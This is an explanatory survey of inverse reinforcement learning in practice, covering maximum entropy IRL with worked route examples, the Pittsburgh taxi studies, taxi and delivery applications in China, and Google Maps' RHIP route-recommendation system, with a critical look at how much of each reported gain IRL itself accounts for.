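# Inverse reinforcement learning in practice: where it has been used and how well it worked

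## How inverse reinforcement learning works and what counts as real-world use

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed behavior, assuming that the behavior roughly maximizes that reward. A reward is a number that scores a state, an action or a whole path. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, a researcher records what taxi drivers, pilots, doctors or animals did and infers a reward function under which those choices make sense.

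*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to Kalman, who in 1964 took a control law as given and looked for the function it optimizes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) carried the problem over to reinforcement learning and named two uses for solving it: acquiring skilled behavior from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system optimizes. IRL appeals to engineers because people can usually do a task far more easily than they can write a formula for doing it well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, repeat an earlier complaint that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would get a robot to scramble an egg. To their knowledge,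 the largest published real-world application of IRL is route recommendation in Google Maps.

### A road network as a decision problem

Most IRL work describes behavior with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists mainly of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A road network fits this form well. The state is the road segment the car is on, the actions are the turns available at the end of it, and each turn leads to a known next segment. The reward is negative, a penalty for time, fuel or stress, so researchers often speak of a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The penalties stop at the destination. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used this setup to model Pittsburgh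 taxi drivers and popularized the choice rule explained below.

The reward depends on features, which are measurable properties of a state or path: minutes of delay, miles of highway, number of left turns. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum, and the weights are the only unknowns:

reward(path) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Some later systems replace the sum with a neural network. A demonstration is the sequence of segments and turns in one recorded trip. A planner is any procedure that finds a good path for a given reward, such as the route search in a navigation app.

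In this basic setup, people choose the states and features, the planner usually already exists, and IRL estimates the weights. If drivers avoid a street because it floods, but no feature records flooding, no choice of weights will capture that reason.

### The loop and the choice rule

The basic IRL algorithm guesses a set of reward weights, runs the planner with them, and compares the planner's paths with the demonstrations feature by feature. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the gap and repeats. If the planner's routes contain more left turns than the drivers' routes do, the algorithm raises the penalty for left turns. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes most IRL algorithms as some version of this alternation between updating the reward and re-optimizing the behavior.

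Most of the computation goes into planning, because each adjustment to the reward function requires solving the planning problem again. Rawat and Rust note that one sweep of a standard method takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities used to describe the situation, so four quantities with 50 values each give 6.25 million states. Road networks require less computation because each segment connects to only a few others.

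Suppose a town has three routes between the same two points, with delays of 1, 2 and 3 minutes, and the reward of a route is −w times its delay. The recorded drivers average about 1.68 minutes. For any positive w, a planner that always picks the best route takes the 1-minute route every time, so it averages 1 minute and cannot match the drivers. The only weight that makes every recorded trip optimal is zero, at which all the routes tie. But drivers who were indifferent to delay would pick at random and average 2 minutes, so zero also describes the recorded drivers poorly.

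Maximum entropy IRL gets around this by allowing for noisy choices. Its rule is

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards have equal probability, and each extra minute of delay multiplies a route's probability by exp(−w). For the three routes this gives:

| w | 1-minute route | 2-minute route | 3-minute route | Mean delay |
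|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.15 |

If the first guess is w = 1, the model's mean delay is 1.42 minutes. The real drivers accept more delay than that, so the weight is too large. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction that makes the recorded trips more probable, equals the average feature total in the demonstrations minus the average under the model. Recent work such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still relies on this result. Here the gap is 0.26 minutes. Delay enters the reward with weight −w, so a positive gap lowers w. If each step is as large as the current gap, w goes from 1 to 0.74, then 0.61, then 0.55, and settles at about 0.5, where the model's mean delay reaches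 1.68 minutes.

Matching the average delay does not by itself determine what share of drivers takes each route. The average is 1.68 minutes if 32% of drivers take the short route and 68% the middle one, but also if 66% take the shortest and 34% the longest. The model uses an exponential distribution because, of all the distributions that match the average, it has the greatest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out, and so adds no preference beyond what the delay data require. Real drivers may have such a preference. If they avoid the middle route, the model will match their average delay but still get their routes wrong until someone adds a feature that distinguishes the middle route.

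A real map has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the probabilities by working backward from the destination. For each segment, they add up exp(reward) over all onward paths, reusing the totals for the segments that come next. The probability of each turn is the share of the segment's total that comes from paths taking that turn. A forward pass from the origin then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of trips across each segment, which gives the expected features.

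The simple rule is exact only when each action has one possible outcome, such as a turn at a junction. Rawat and Rust explain that when chance also affects the outcome, the original formulation has a risk-seeking bias because it treats randomness in the world like randomness in the driver's choices. In 2010, Ziebart and co-workers published a corrected version, maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the choices.

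### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Different rewards can produce the same route choices, so a fitted weight of 0.5 does not establish that the drivers' true reward is minus half a point per minute. Adding 10 to the reward of every route multiplies Z and each term in it by the same factor, so the shares do not change. The scale is also ambiguous, because a low weight may mean that drivers hardly mind delay or that they mind it a good deal but choose carelessly, and the data would be the same in both cases.

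Correlated features cause more trouble in practice. Suppose the three routes also have 1, 2 and 3 left turns. Then a penalty of 0.5 per minute, a penalty of 0.5 per turn, and a penalty of 0.25 for each all yield the same shares, and no number of trips on these routes will show which is right. Suppose a fourth route then opens with 1 minute of delay and 3 left turns. If the drivers' reward depends only on delay, the new route is as good as the best old one and draws about 34% of them. If it depends only on turns, the new route is as bad as the worst old one and draws about 16%. So two rewards that fit the recorded trips equally well give predictions for the new route that differ by a factor of about two.

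For maximum entropy models in general, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a closed form for the full set of rewards that match the observed behavior. Almost any function of state and time can be used to build a reward that yields exactly that behavior. Rawat and Rust give the extreme case, a reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, which always fits perfectly but only restates the behavior. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward is what the drivers care about.

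More varied data can help narrow down the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that a reward can be identified, up to a constant, when a researcher can watch the same agent in two environments that work differently enough. The fourth route is a small example of how variety helps, because the share of drivers who take it lets a researcher separate the effect of delay from that of turns. A researcher with records from one city or one hospital rarely has such varied data and has to choose among the possible rewards by assumption.

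### Predicting, controlling, explaining

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Predicting which existing streets will be congested at five o'clock only requires the right share of traffic on each one, so any reward that reproduces those shares will do.

Control tolerates an incorrect reward nearly as well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm may never recover the expert's reward and still perform close to the expert, as measured by that unknown reward. In the route example, if a machine matches the drivers' mean delay of 1.68, both have a mean reward of −1.68w, whatever the value of w. Matching the features is enough if the true reward depends only on those features and the machine faces the same roads.

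Explaining behavior is the most demanding use of inverse reinforcement learning because the inferred reward itself has to be right. If a biologist reports what an animal values, or a health researcher reports what doctors prioritize, any other reward that fits the data is a competing explanation.

Direct imitation is a competing approach to prediction and control that trains a model to reproduce the demonstrated actions or trajectories without inferring a reward. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, treats each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. The classic weakness is distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the system meets when it acts. For example, a small steering error can put a car somewhere no demonstrator ever was, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the errors can compound. Theorists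 have put bounds on how fast they do.

Gammelli and colleagues give the usual argument for IRL. A cloned driver learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited, whereas a driver with an inferred preference for fast roads and few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. This holds only if the inferred preference is correct. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward fitted to city traffic may mix up what drivers want with how city traffic moves, and that a car optimizing it could then fail on rural roads. Cloning has the same problem, and the misjudged fourth route is a small example of it.

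### How far a system got, and how much of that was IRL

Any reported success outside simulation raises two questions: how far did the system get, and how much did IRL contribute?

Three levels of evidence are enough to describe how close an application came to real-world use. Offline evaluation means testing on recorded data without letting the system act, for instance by fitting the weights on some trips and predicting the rest. In a physical test, the learned reward guides the movement of a car, helicopter or walking robot. A product in use serves people in their everyday activities.

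*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale than the three levels used here. It sorts systems into six levels, from simulation only, through laboratory and then real-world trials of increasing variety, up to commercial products. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) uses the same scale. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the grading is partly subjective, since many papers describe a single real-world trial. The same caution applies to the middle of the three levels used here, which covers anything from one successful flight to months of road testing.

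A higher level does not mean better science. A study of how animals forage isn't meant to produce a working system, and recorded behavior may be enough evidence for its claim. For control, offline results are a poor guide to performance, because recordings cannot show what would have happened if the system had acted differently from the demonstrator.

It is harder to tell how much IRL contributed to a working system, because the system also includes a map, features that people picked, a planner, safety rules and often a good deal of hand tuning. IRL may have set only a dozen weights, or it may account for most of the system's performance. A useful comparison keeps everything else fixed, either by running the same planner with weights an engineer chose or by training a direct imitation method on the same demonstrations. In the three-route town, the obvious baseline is a planner that minimizes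 delay, and IRL's contribution is only the improvement that the learned weights make over that baseline.

Published accounts of IRL applications can include systems that don't use IRL. In their discussion of such applications, Rawat and Rust cite a driving system by Lu and colleagues (2023) that had 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. That system combined behavioral cloning with ordinary reinforcement learning, and neither method infers a reward from demonstrations. The result supports giving a driving system a reward, but it isn't evidence for or against using IRL to get that reward.

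## Predicting the routes and destinations of Pittsburgh taxi drivers

The Pittsburgh taxi study was the first application of maximum entropy IRL. Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University published it as two papers in 2008, and they knew of no earlier IRL problem with as much recorded behavior. The maximum entropy paper compared the new choice rule with other IRL methods. The other paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), added traffic and time of day and compared the model with methods that infer no reward.

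The Carnegie Mellon group wanted a navigation device that would recommend the route an experienced driver would take, which is often not the fastest. In an earlier study of 102 drivers, only 35% of their 2,517 routes were the ones a commercial planner rated fastest. The group also asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take between two familiar places. No route got more than eight votes under any conditions, and 15 of the 21 switched routes depending on the hour or the weather.

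### From GPS traces to a reward

Twenty-five Yellow Cab drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years, carried GPS loggers for three months. The loggers recorded a position every 6 to 10 seconds while the cab was moving and covered over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road map had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them.

GPS readings are noisy, so the group matched them to roads with a particle filter, a program that simulates many vehicles driving around the map and concentrates on those whose positions best fit the readings. The group then cut each trace into trips wherever the cab stayed nearly still for long enough. Letting out a passenger can take no longer than waiting at a red light, so some recorded destinations are probably wrong. This gave about 13,000 trips, of which the group discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular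 or too noisy.

The maximum entropy paper describes each route with 22 features: miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, plus counts of each kind of turn. All drivers and destinations share one set of weights. The group fitted the weights by matching feature totals, as in the three-route town, but considered only reasonably good paths to save computation. Fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour converts the weights into seconds. Each extra road segment counts as 1.4 seconds of driving, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

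*Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses more information. It adds reports of accidents, congestion and closures, updated every 15 minutes, and versions of the road features that apply only at certain hours, so that a mile of interstate can be less attractive at rush hour. It also gives every road segment its own weight, to capture reasons for choosing or avoiding a road that the map doesn't record, and penalizes large weights to keep the model from memorizing the training trips. The paper's main argument is that learning why drivers like a road lets the model generalize to places they have never visited. The segment weights fit awkwardly with that argument, because a weight learned for one street can't be applied to any other.

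### Next turn and full route

The first test gave the model the destination and measured how often it correctly predicted the driver's choice at 55,725 intersections with more than one option. Random guessing was right 46.4% of the time. The comparison was with Markov models, which predict from what drivers did before at the same intersection, given either the last few road segments or the destination, and the best of these was right 86.2% of the time. The IRL model reached 91.0% without the traffic and time features and 93.2% with them.

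The Markov model, which relies on looking up past trips, became less accurate when it was given the destination. It was right 85.8% of the time when the whole map was treated as a single destination, but only 59.3% of the time when the map was divided into four million cells, because almost no past trips matched both the intersection and the cell. The IRL model avoids this problem because it learns the cost of a left turn from every left turn in the data, and the planner can apply that cost to a new destination.

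In the second test, the model had to predict a trip's whole route from its start and end. The two papers split the data differently, so the table shows their results separately.

| Paper and share of trips used for training | Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy paper, 20% | Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| | Maximum margin planning (earlier IRL) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
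| | Action-based IRL | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| | Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |
| *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 80% | Markov model | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| | Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| | Maximum entropy IRL with context | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The 17-point lead over the fastest route in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* overstates what IRL contributed, because the IRL model had live traffic reports while the fastest-route baseline estimated travel times from each road's length and speed class. The comparison in the maximum entropy paper is fairer because neither model had traffic data, and there the lead is about 10 points. Action-based IRL, an older method, achieved about three-quarters of that gain, so most of the benefit came from learning the weights and a smaller part from the maximum entropy rule. Neither paper compared IRL with a planner whose turn and road-type penalties an engineer had set by hand,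 which would have been a tougher baseline.

The maximum entropy rule has an advantage over action-based IRL because it assigns probability to whole routes instead of splitting it at each fork. Suppose three routes are equally good, but the first fork leads to one of them on the left and two on the right. An action-based model gives the left route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

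### Inferring the destination with Bayes' rule

A driver on a familiar trip seldom enters a destination, so the third test was to infer it from the first part of the route. Bayes' rule turns a model that predicts routes from destinations into one that predicts destinations from routes:

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(route so far | destination) × P(destination)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each destination before the trip begins, which the group estimated from past trips. The reward model supplies the likelihood of the partial route. For a cab that started at A and has reached B, it is

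P(route from A to B | d) = exp(reward of that route) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d)

where Z(B→d) is the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from B to destination d. The first factor is the same for every destination, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is the ratio of the two Z terms, which is low when the driver has gone out of the way for that destination.

Suppose a cab can leave A by a west road or an east road, and its passenger is going to either the airport or the hospital. A trip to the airport has a reward of −3 by the west road and −5 by the east road, and these values are reversed for the hospital. A driver going to the airport takes the west road with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.88, and a driver going to the hospital takes it with probability 0.12. If 20% of past trips went to the airport and 80% to the hospital, multiplying these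 shares by the probabilities of going west gives 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 for the airport and 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 for the hospital. Dividing each by their sum shows that, once the cab goes west, the probability that it is going to the airport rises from 20% to 65%.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* tested this on 1,881 withheld trips, measuring the distance in kilometers between the predicted and real destinations. One of the other methods compared was Predestination, a Microsoft system described below.

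| Share of trip observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model (10 × 10 grid) | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Predestination (80 × 80 grid) | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

IRL was clearly better early in the trip and about level with Predestination from the middle on. Both used the same prior, so the difference comes from how they evaluate the partial route. The figures for these two methods use the probability-weighted average of the possible destinations. When the IRL prediction was instead the single most probable destination, the error after 10% of the trip was 11.18 km. Averaging keeps the typical error down, but the average can fall somewhere nobody would want to go, so it is less useful for suggesting a restaurant near the destination.

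### Commuters are a different problem

Two years earlier, in *Predestination*, Krumm and Horvitz (2006) had used Bayes' rule to predict drivers' destinations without learning a reward. They collected 7,335 trips from 169 volunteers, mostly around Seattle, and divided the area into 1,600 cells of one square kilometer. Their prior favored places the driver had visited before, then nearby places, and gave little weight to lakes and other unlikely terrain. For each candidate destination, they calculated how much the trip so far had reduced the ideal driving time to it, then divided that reduction by the time the driver had actually spent. An efficient trip to that destination would give a ratio near 1. This method assumes that drivers care about time, whereas IRL estimates drivers' preferences from their behavior.

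Halfway through a trip, Predestination's median error was 2 km when it had nearly all of a driver's usual destinations and 3 km when it had only the earlier days of that driver's records. The Carnegie Mellon version of the method was about 5 km off at the halfway point on the Pittsburgh taxis. The comparison is loose because the cities, priors and error measures may all differ, but one would expect a larger error for drivers who rarely repeat a trip.

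Simmons, Browning and colleagues (2006), in *Learning to Predict Driver Route and Destination Intent*, reported about 98% accuracy in most cases on almost a month of everyday driving. Their hidden Markov model learns a driver's habitual routes and destinations and infers the current ones from GPS data. The 98% measures something different from the 93.2% for taxis. *Route Prediction From Trip Observations* (2008) reports that Simmons and colleagues had 46 trips and predicted the next road segment with up to 99% accuracy. Ziebart and colleagues point out that 95% of the decisions in that evaluation had only one option. If the model got all of those right, an overall accuracy of 99% means 80% accuracy on the decisions with more than one option, and 98% means 60%.

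The same correction lowers the 90% accuracy that Krumm (2008), *A Markov Model for Driver Turn Prediction*, reported for predicting the next segment. According to Ziebart and colleagues, 28% of the moves in Krumm's evaluation were forced. Accuracy where drivers had a real choice would therefore be about 86%, almost exactly what the best Markov model achieved on the taxi data.

Still, memory works well for commuters. In the airport example, suppose the driver works at the hospital and goes there on 98% of trips. After the same westward turn, the airport's probability is only 13%, so the prior largely determines the prediction and a detailed model of road costs adds little. A taxi driver gets a new destination from each passenger, and few past trips have the same start and end, so a method that works out a sensible route between any two points is more useful. Ziebart and colleagues expected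 ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict than taxi drivers', but their routes to be somewhat harder because ordinary drivers take less efficient routes.

### What taxi drivers learn

In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) used records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen to study how drivers look for passengers. They defined a state as a map cell during a five-minute interval, which gave about 330,000 states. In each state, a driver could stay put or move to a neighboring cell. Ten features described each state, including the usual number of pickups, traffic, and the distances to the train station and the driver's home. Pan, Li and colleagues used relative entropy IRL because there were so many states and they had no good estimate of where the next passenger would want to go. This variant works from sampled trajectories and needs no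 model of how actions change the state.

The main analysis compared two groups of 200 drivers each during the second half of 2016. The weights on pickups, trip time and traffic changed significantly over gaps of more than three months among drivers whose hourly earnings had risen most, while no weight changed significantly among drivers with steady earnings. One improving driver's hourly earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan, and the driver began searching in busier areas in the morning rush.

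Pan and colleagues describe these changes as changes in preference, but the data don't support a conclusion that strong. A driver who always wanted more fares but only gradually learned where to find them would leave the same records. IRL also assumes near-optimal behavior, which is why Pan and colleagues selected high earners, but drivers whose earnings were still rising fast had evidently not been behaving optimally. The data clearly show that drivers changed where they searched, and a new driver might find that useful whatever the cause.

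### A comparison with imitation in Shanghai

The Pittsburgh study did not compare IRL with a modern form of direct imitation. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) made this comparison using 24,470 taxi trips on a small, 712-segment part of Shanghai's road network. It excluded trips of fewer than 15 segments because about 80% of them followed the shortest path and all the models performed about equally well on them.

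The method, adversarial IRL, trains two neural networks against each other. One generates trips, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The second network is structured so that a reward can be extracted from it, and the first is trained by reinforcement learning to maximize that reward. This avoids solving the full planning problem after each update. Behavioral cloning used a similar network, trained to predict each turn directly.

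Adversarial IRL predicted routes best on every measure, ahead of cloning and the standard statistical models of route choice. On destinations absent from the training set, cloning did much worse than the other methods with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well as IRL with 10,000. Cloning also came close to IRL in predicting the traffic on each road. With 10,000 trips, fitting the IRL model took about five hours, compared with about three hours for cloning and four minutes for recursive logit, one of the statistical models.

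The result against recursive logit is harder to credit to IRL, because recursive logit is nearly IRL itself. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of the field by Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), shows that under standard assumptions recursive logit uses the same equations as maximum entropy IRL. Transport economists and machine-learning researchers had developed much the same model in different ways. Zhao and Liang added a neural reward that could depend on the destination, with features such as the shortest remaining distance. Without these features, the generated trips often went in circles, and the average edit distance, roughly the share of a route's segments that would have to change to match a real trip, rose from 0.23 to 0.83.

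Tran and colleagues consider prediction for unseen destinations one of the better-supported results in transport. They find much less evidence that learned rewards carry over to another city or predict how drivers respond to a real toll or road closure. Zhao and Liang simulated a closure but had no records of real drivers' responses to compare with the results. A driver may detour around a toll road to avoid the toll, but also because of a school drop-off or missing information, or the detour may only reflect a gap in the GPS trace. A flexible reward can fit the data in any of these cases. Models that predict routes directly have also improved. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) attributes the better accuracy of sequence models such as RoutesFormer to their use of longer stretches of each trip.

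### Delivery riders and products in use

Both Pittsburgh papers report only offline evaluations. Ziebart and colleagues proposed using their model to recommend routes but did not test this with drivers. They tested its predictions instead because the quality of a recommendation is hard to measure. Pan and colleagues also used only recorded trips, as did Zhao and Liang.

IRL came closer to everyday use in food delivery. In China, delivery riders on e-bikes did not take the system's recommended route on most orders, and the road map was outdated or incomplete in some areas. In *Integrating Dijkstra's algorithm into deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) learned the riders' preferences from their GPS traces, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, as the planner. In 2022, Liu and Jiang applied deep IRL to personalized routes for ride-hailing,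 taking real-time traffic into account.

*Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms* describes the system that the Chinese delivery company Meituan uses to assign orders to couriers, and lists inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) among its keywords. Since the system's introduction in 2019, average delivery time has fallen by 20.96% and the distance a courier travels per order by 23.77%. These figures are for the whole system, which also includes order assignment and other kinds of machine learning, so they do not measure IRL's contribution. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) later deployed a graph-based model on Meituan's online platform to predict couriers' routes. The model was trained directly on past routes and reached an accuracy of 0.819, well above the heuristic then in use.

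## Recommending routes in Google Maps

Google applied IRL to a far larger road network than the Pittsburgh taxi study did and, unlike that study, compared it with penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) aimed to recommend the route travelers would choose for themselves between any two points in the world. Their road graph has 200 million states, each a road segment. The features include distance, speed limit, road surface, road type and a travel time predicted from historical traffic.

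The demonstrations were de-identified trips by people navigating with Google Maps. The group took them from a two-week period, split them by date, and used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. It removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometers and about 100 road segments. A separate, smaller dataset covered two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, whose trips averaged 3 kilometers.

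### Fitting the world's roads into memory

The features of the whole road network would not fit in the machines' fast memory for even one update of the reward. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) therefore divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and assigned every trip to exactly one region so that the models could train in parallel. They explain that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because IRL has to consider all the reasonable routes between a trip's start and end.

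The group then compressed the graph. The computer stores it as a table with one row per segment and one column per possible next segment, so the segment with the most continuations determines the table's width. The group made the table narrower by splitting segments with many continuations. For example, a segment with five continuations can become two linked entries with three each. Where a segment has only one continuation, the driver has no decision to make, so the group merged it with the next segment and added up their features. Merging is exact for a linear reward, because the reward of the summed features equals the sum of the rewards, but only approximate for a neural network. In a test, splitting and merging together made the table 58% smaller and training 2.7 times as fast, and accuracy hardly changed.

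A better starting point for each segment's Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all onward paths, also saved time. The standard method starts with zero everywhere except the destination and spreads the totals outward by one segment per step, so a segment 300 turns away stays at zero until step 300. MaxEnt++ starts each segment at exp(reward) of its best path, which a shortest-path search finds quickly. In the three-route town with a weight of 0.5, Z is 1.20 and the best route contributes 0.61 of it, so the calculation starts about halfway to the answer. On the real road network, training ran 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

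Computing Z amounts to finding the dominant eigenvector of a matrix, but an off-the-shelf eigenvector solver was accurate only near the destination, because Z shrinks exponentially with distance and the solver had no version that works with logarithms. A direct solver for the forward pass was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes but gave no benefit on larger ones.

### Planning with a limited horizon

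Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), the group's new algorithm, combines the noisy choices of maximum entropy IRL with the speed of a shortest-path search. It uses a probabilistic planner for the first H steps and a shortest-path planner after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

1. A shortest-path search finds v₀(s), the reward of the best path from each segment s to the destination.
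2. The algorithm updates these values H times using vₕ(s) = log Σ exp(reward of turn + vₕ₋₁(next segment)), where the sum runs over the turns available at s. The last update also gives the probability of each turn.
3. From every segment on the recorded trip, the algorithm follows these turn probabilities for H steps and the best path from there on. The result is the expected use of each road segment.
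4. It repeats step 3 with the driver's actual turn as the first move. It then raises the reward of segments that appear more often after the driver's turn and lowers the reward of those that appear less often.

H changes how the planner splits drivers in the earlier example, where one of three equally good routes goes left at the first fork and two go right. With H = 0, the planner sends everyone down a single best route. With H = 1, it counts only the best route on each side of the fork, so each side gets 50%. With H = 2, it also counts both routes at the second fork, on the right, so the left route gets one third, the same as under maximum entropy IRL.

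Several older methods are therefore special cases of RHIP. H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL (the action-based method in the taxi comparison), and H = ∞ gives maximum entropy IRL.

With H = 10, the method produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the original maximum entropy method. The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy, since the accuracies that Barnes and colleagues plot for different values of H differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. They suggest that people may weigh all the options over the next stretch of road and only approximate what comes later. That is plausible, but such a small difference in accuracy is weak evidence for it.

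A finite horizon also avoids a mathematical failure of maximum entropy IRL, which sums the weights of all possible paths. Longer paths have lower weights, but there are more of them. If every segment leads to two others, the number of paths doubles with each step, so the sum is finite only if each step multiplies a path's weight by less than one half. That requires every segment to have a cost above 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. When the group's learned costs came close to zero, the calculation became unstable, and the group had to choose starting values, learning rates and stopping rules carefully to control it. RHIP sums over alternatives for only H steps, so its sums are always finite.

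### One reward for every destination

Each destination creates a slightly different decision problem, because a good turn on the way to the airport may be a bad one on the way to the hospital. The reward for driving along a given road can stay the same, so only the end point given to the planner changes. A learned policy, by contrast, has to take the destination as an input.

With three possible turns per segment, a table of rewards for 200 million segments has 600 million entries. A table of turn probabilities for every destination would be 200 million times larger. A neural network could avoid a table of that size by sharing parameters between destinations, but Google's servers would then have to run the network at every step of every requested route, about 100 times for an average car trip.

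Learning a reward function lets Google do most of the computation before anyone asks for directions. The servers evaluate the reward model once for each part of the road network, store the scores in a database, and compute shortcuts through the graph. When a request arrives, a fast search finds the path with the highest total reward without running the neural network or RHIP.

This argument concerns computation and speed, and the study did not compare RHIP's accuracy with a cloned policy's. With enough training trips, cloning might have done about as well on new destinations, as it did in Shanghai. But a routing service already scores roads and searches for the best path, and IRL fits that design because it only changes the scores.

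Barnes and colleagues rejected the easier design of learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already returned. The route people took was often not among them, so even a perfect ranking could not have recommended it.

### How large the improvement was

The main measure was exact route match, the share of trips in which the recommended route was identical to the one the person took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding the hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and RHIP reached 49.6%. The group reports a 15.9% improvement over the hand-tuned version, which is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 6.8 percentage points. RHIP still did not match 50.4% of trips.

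Exact match is a strict test, since one different turn in 100 counts as a failure. The study also measured overlap, the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number in either. Overlap rose from 0.691 to 0.721, a relative gain of 4%. Many of the new exact matches may therefore have come from fixing short stretches of routes that were already mostly right.

The gain varied a good deal by city, from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto, again in relative terms.

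The larger headline figure, a 24.1% gain for two-wheelers, comes from experiments in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Kolkata and Manila. Barnes calls both gains global, but the research paper had no worldwide data for two-wheelers. Exact matches in those areas rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The hand-tuned penalties were a weak baseline in this case, since they matched slightly fewer two-wheeler trips than the fastest route did.

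### Which part of the system produced it

The experiments in the nine metropolitan areas combined several reward models with several IRL algorithms. The reward models were a linear reward, a neural network, and segment weights like those in the taxi study. The segment weights gave each link in the road graph its own weight, for a total of 360 million worldwide. This table shows the percentage of car trips matched exactly. The fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, and the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7%.

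| Reward model | Maximum margin (H = 0) | Bayesian IRL (H = 1) | Maximum entropy (H = ∞) | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Segment weights | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network and segment weights | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The choice among the three probabilistic algorithms made little difference. With the best reward model, they scored within 0.4 points of each other, while segment weights added 3.7 to 4.6 points to each. RHIP led the next-best algorithm by 0.2 points, which was not significant at the usual 5% level for cars (p = 0.051) or two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Those p-values are probably somewhat too high, because the test assumes independent results, but both algorithms used the same trips. Allowing for noisy choices did matter. With a linear reward, the maximum margin method, which doesn't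 allow for them, scored almost 3 points below the others and slightly below the hand-tuned penalties.

RHIP gained 7.6 points over the hand-tuned penalties. Learning a linear reward contributed 2.8 of those points, replacing it with a neural network contributed 0.7, and adding the segment weights contributed 4.0. The exact split depends on the order of the steps, but the segment weights account for about half of the gain in any order.

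Every learned model also started from the travel times and penalties that the engineers had set by hand, which training then adjusted. The figures therefore measure what IRL added to an existing reward, and the study did not test how well IRL would have done without one.

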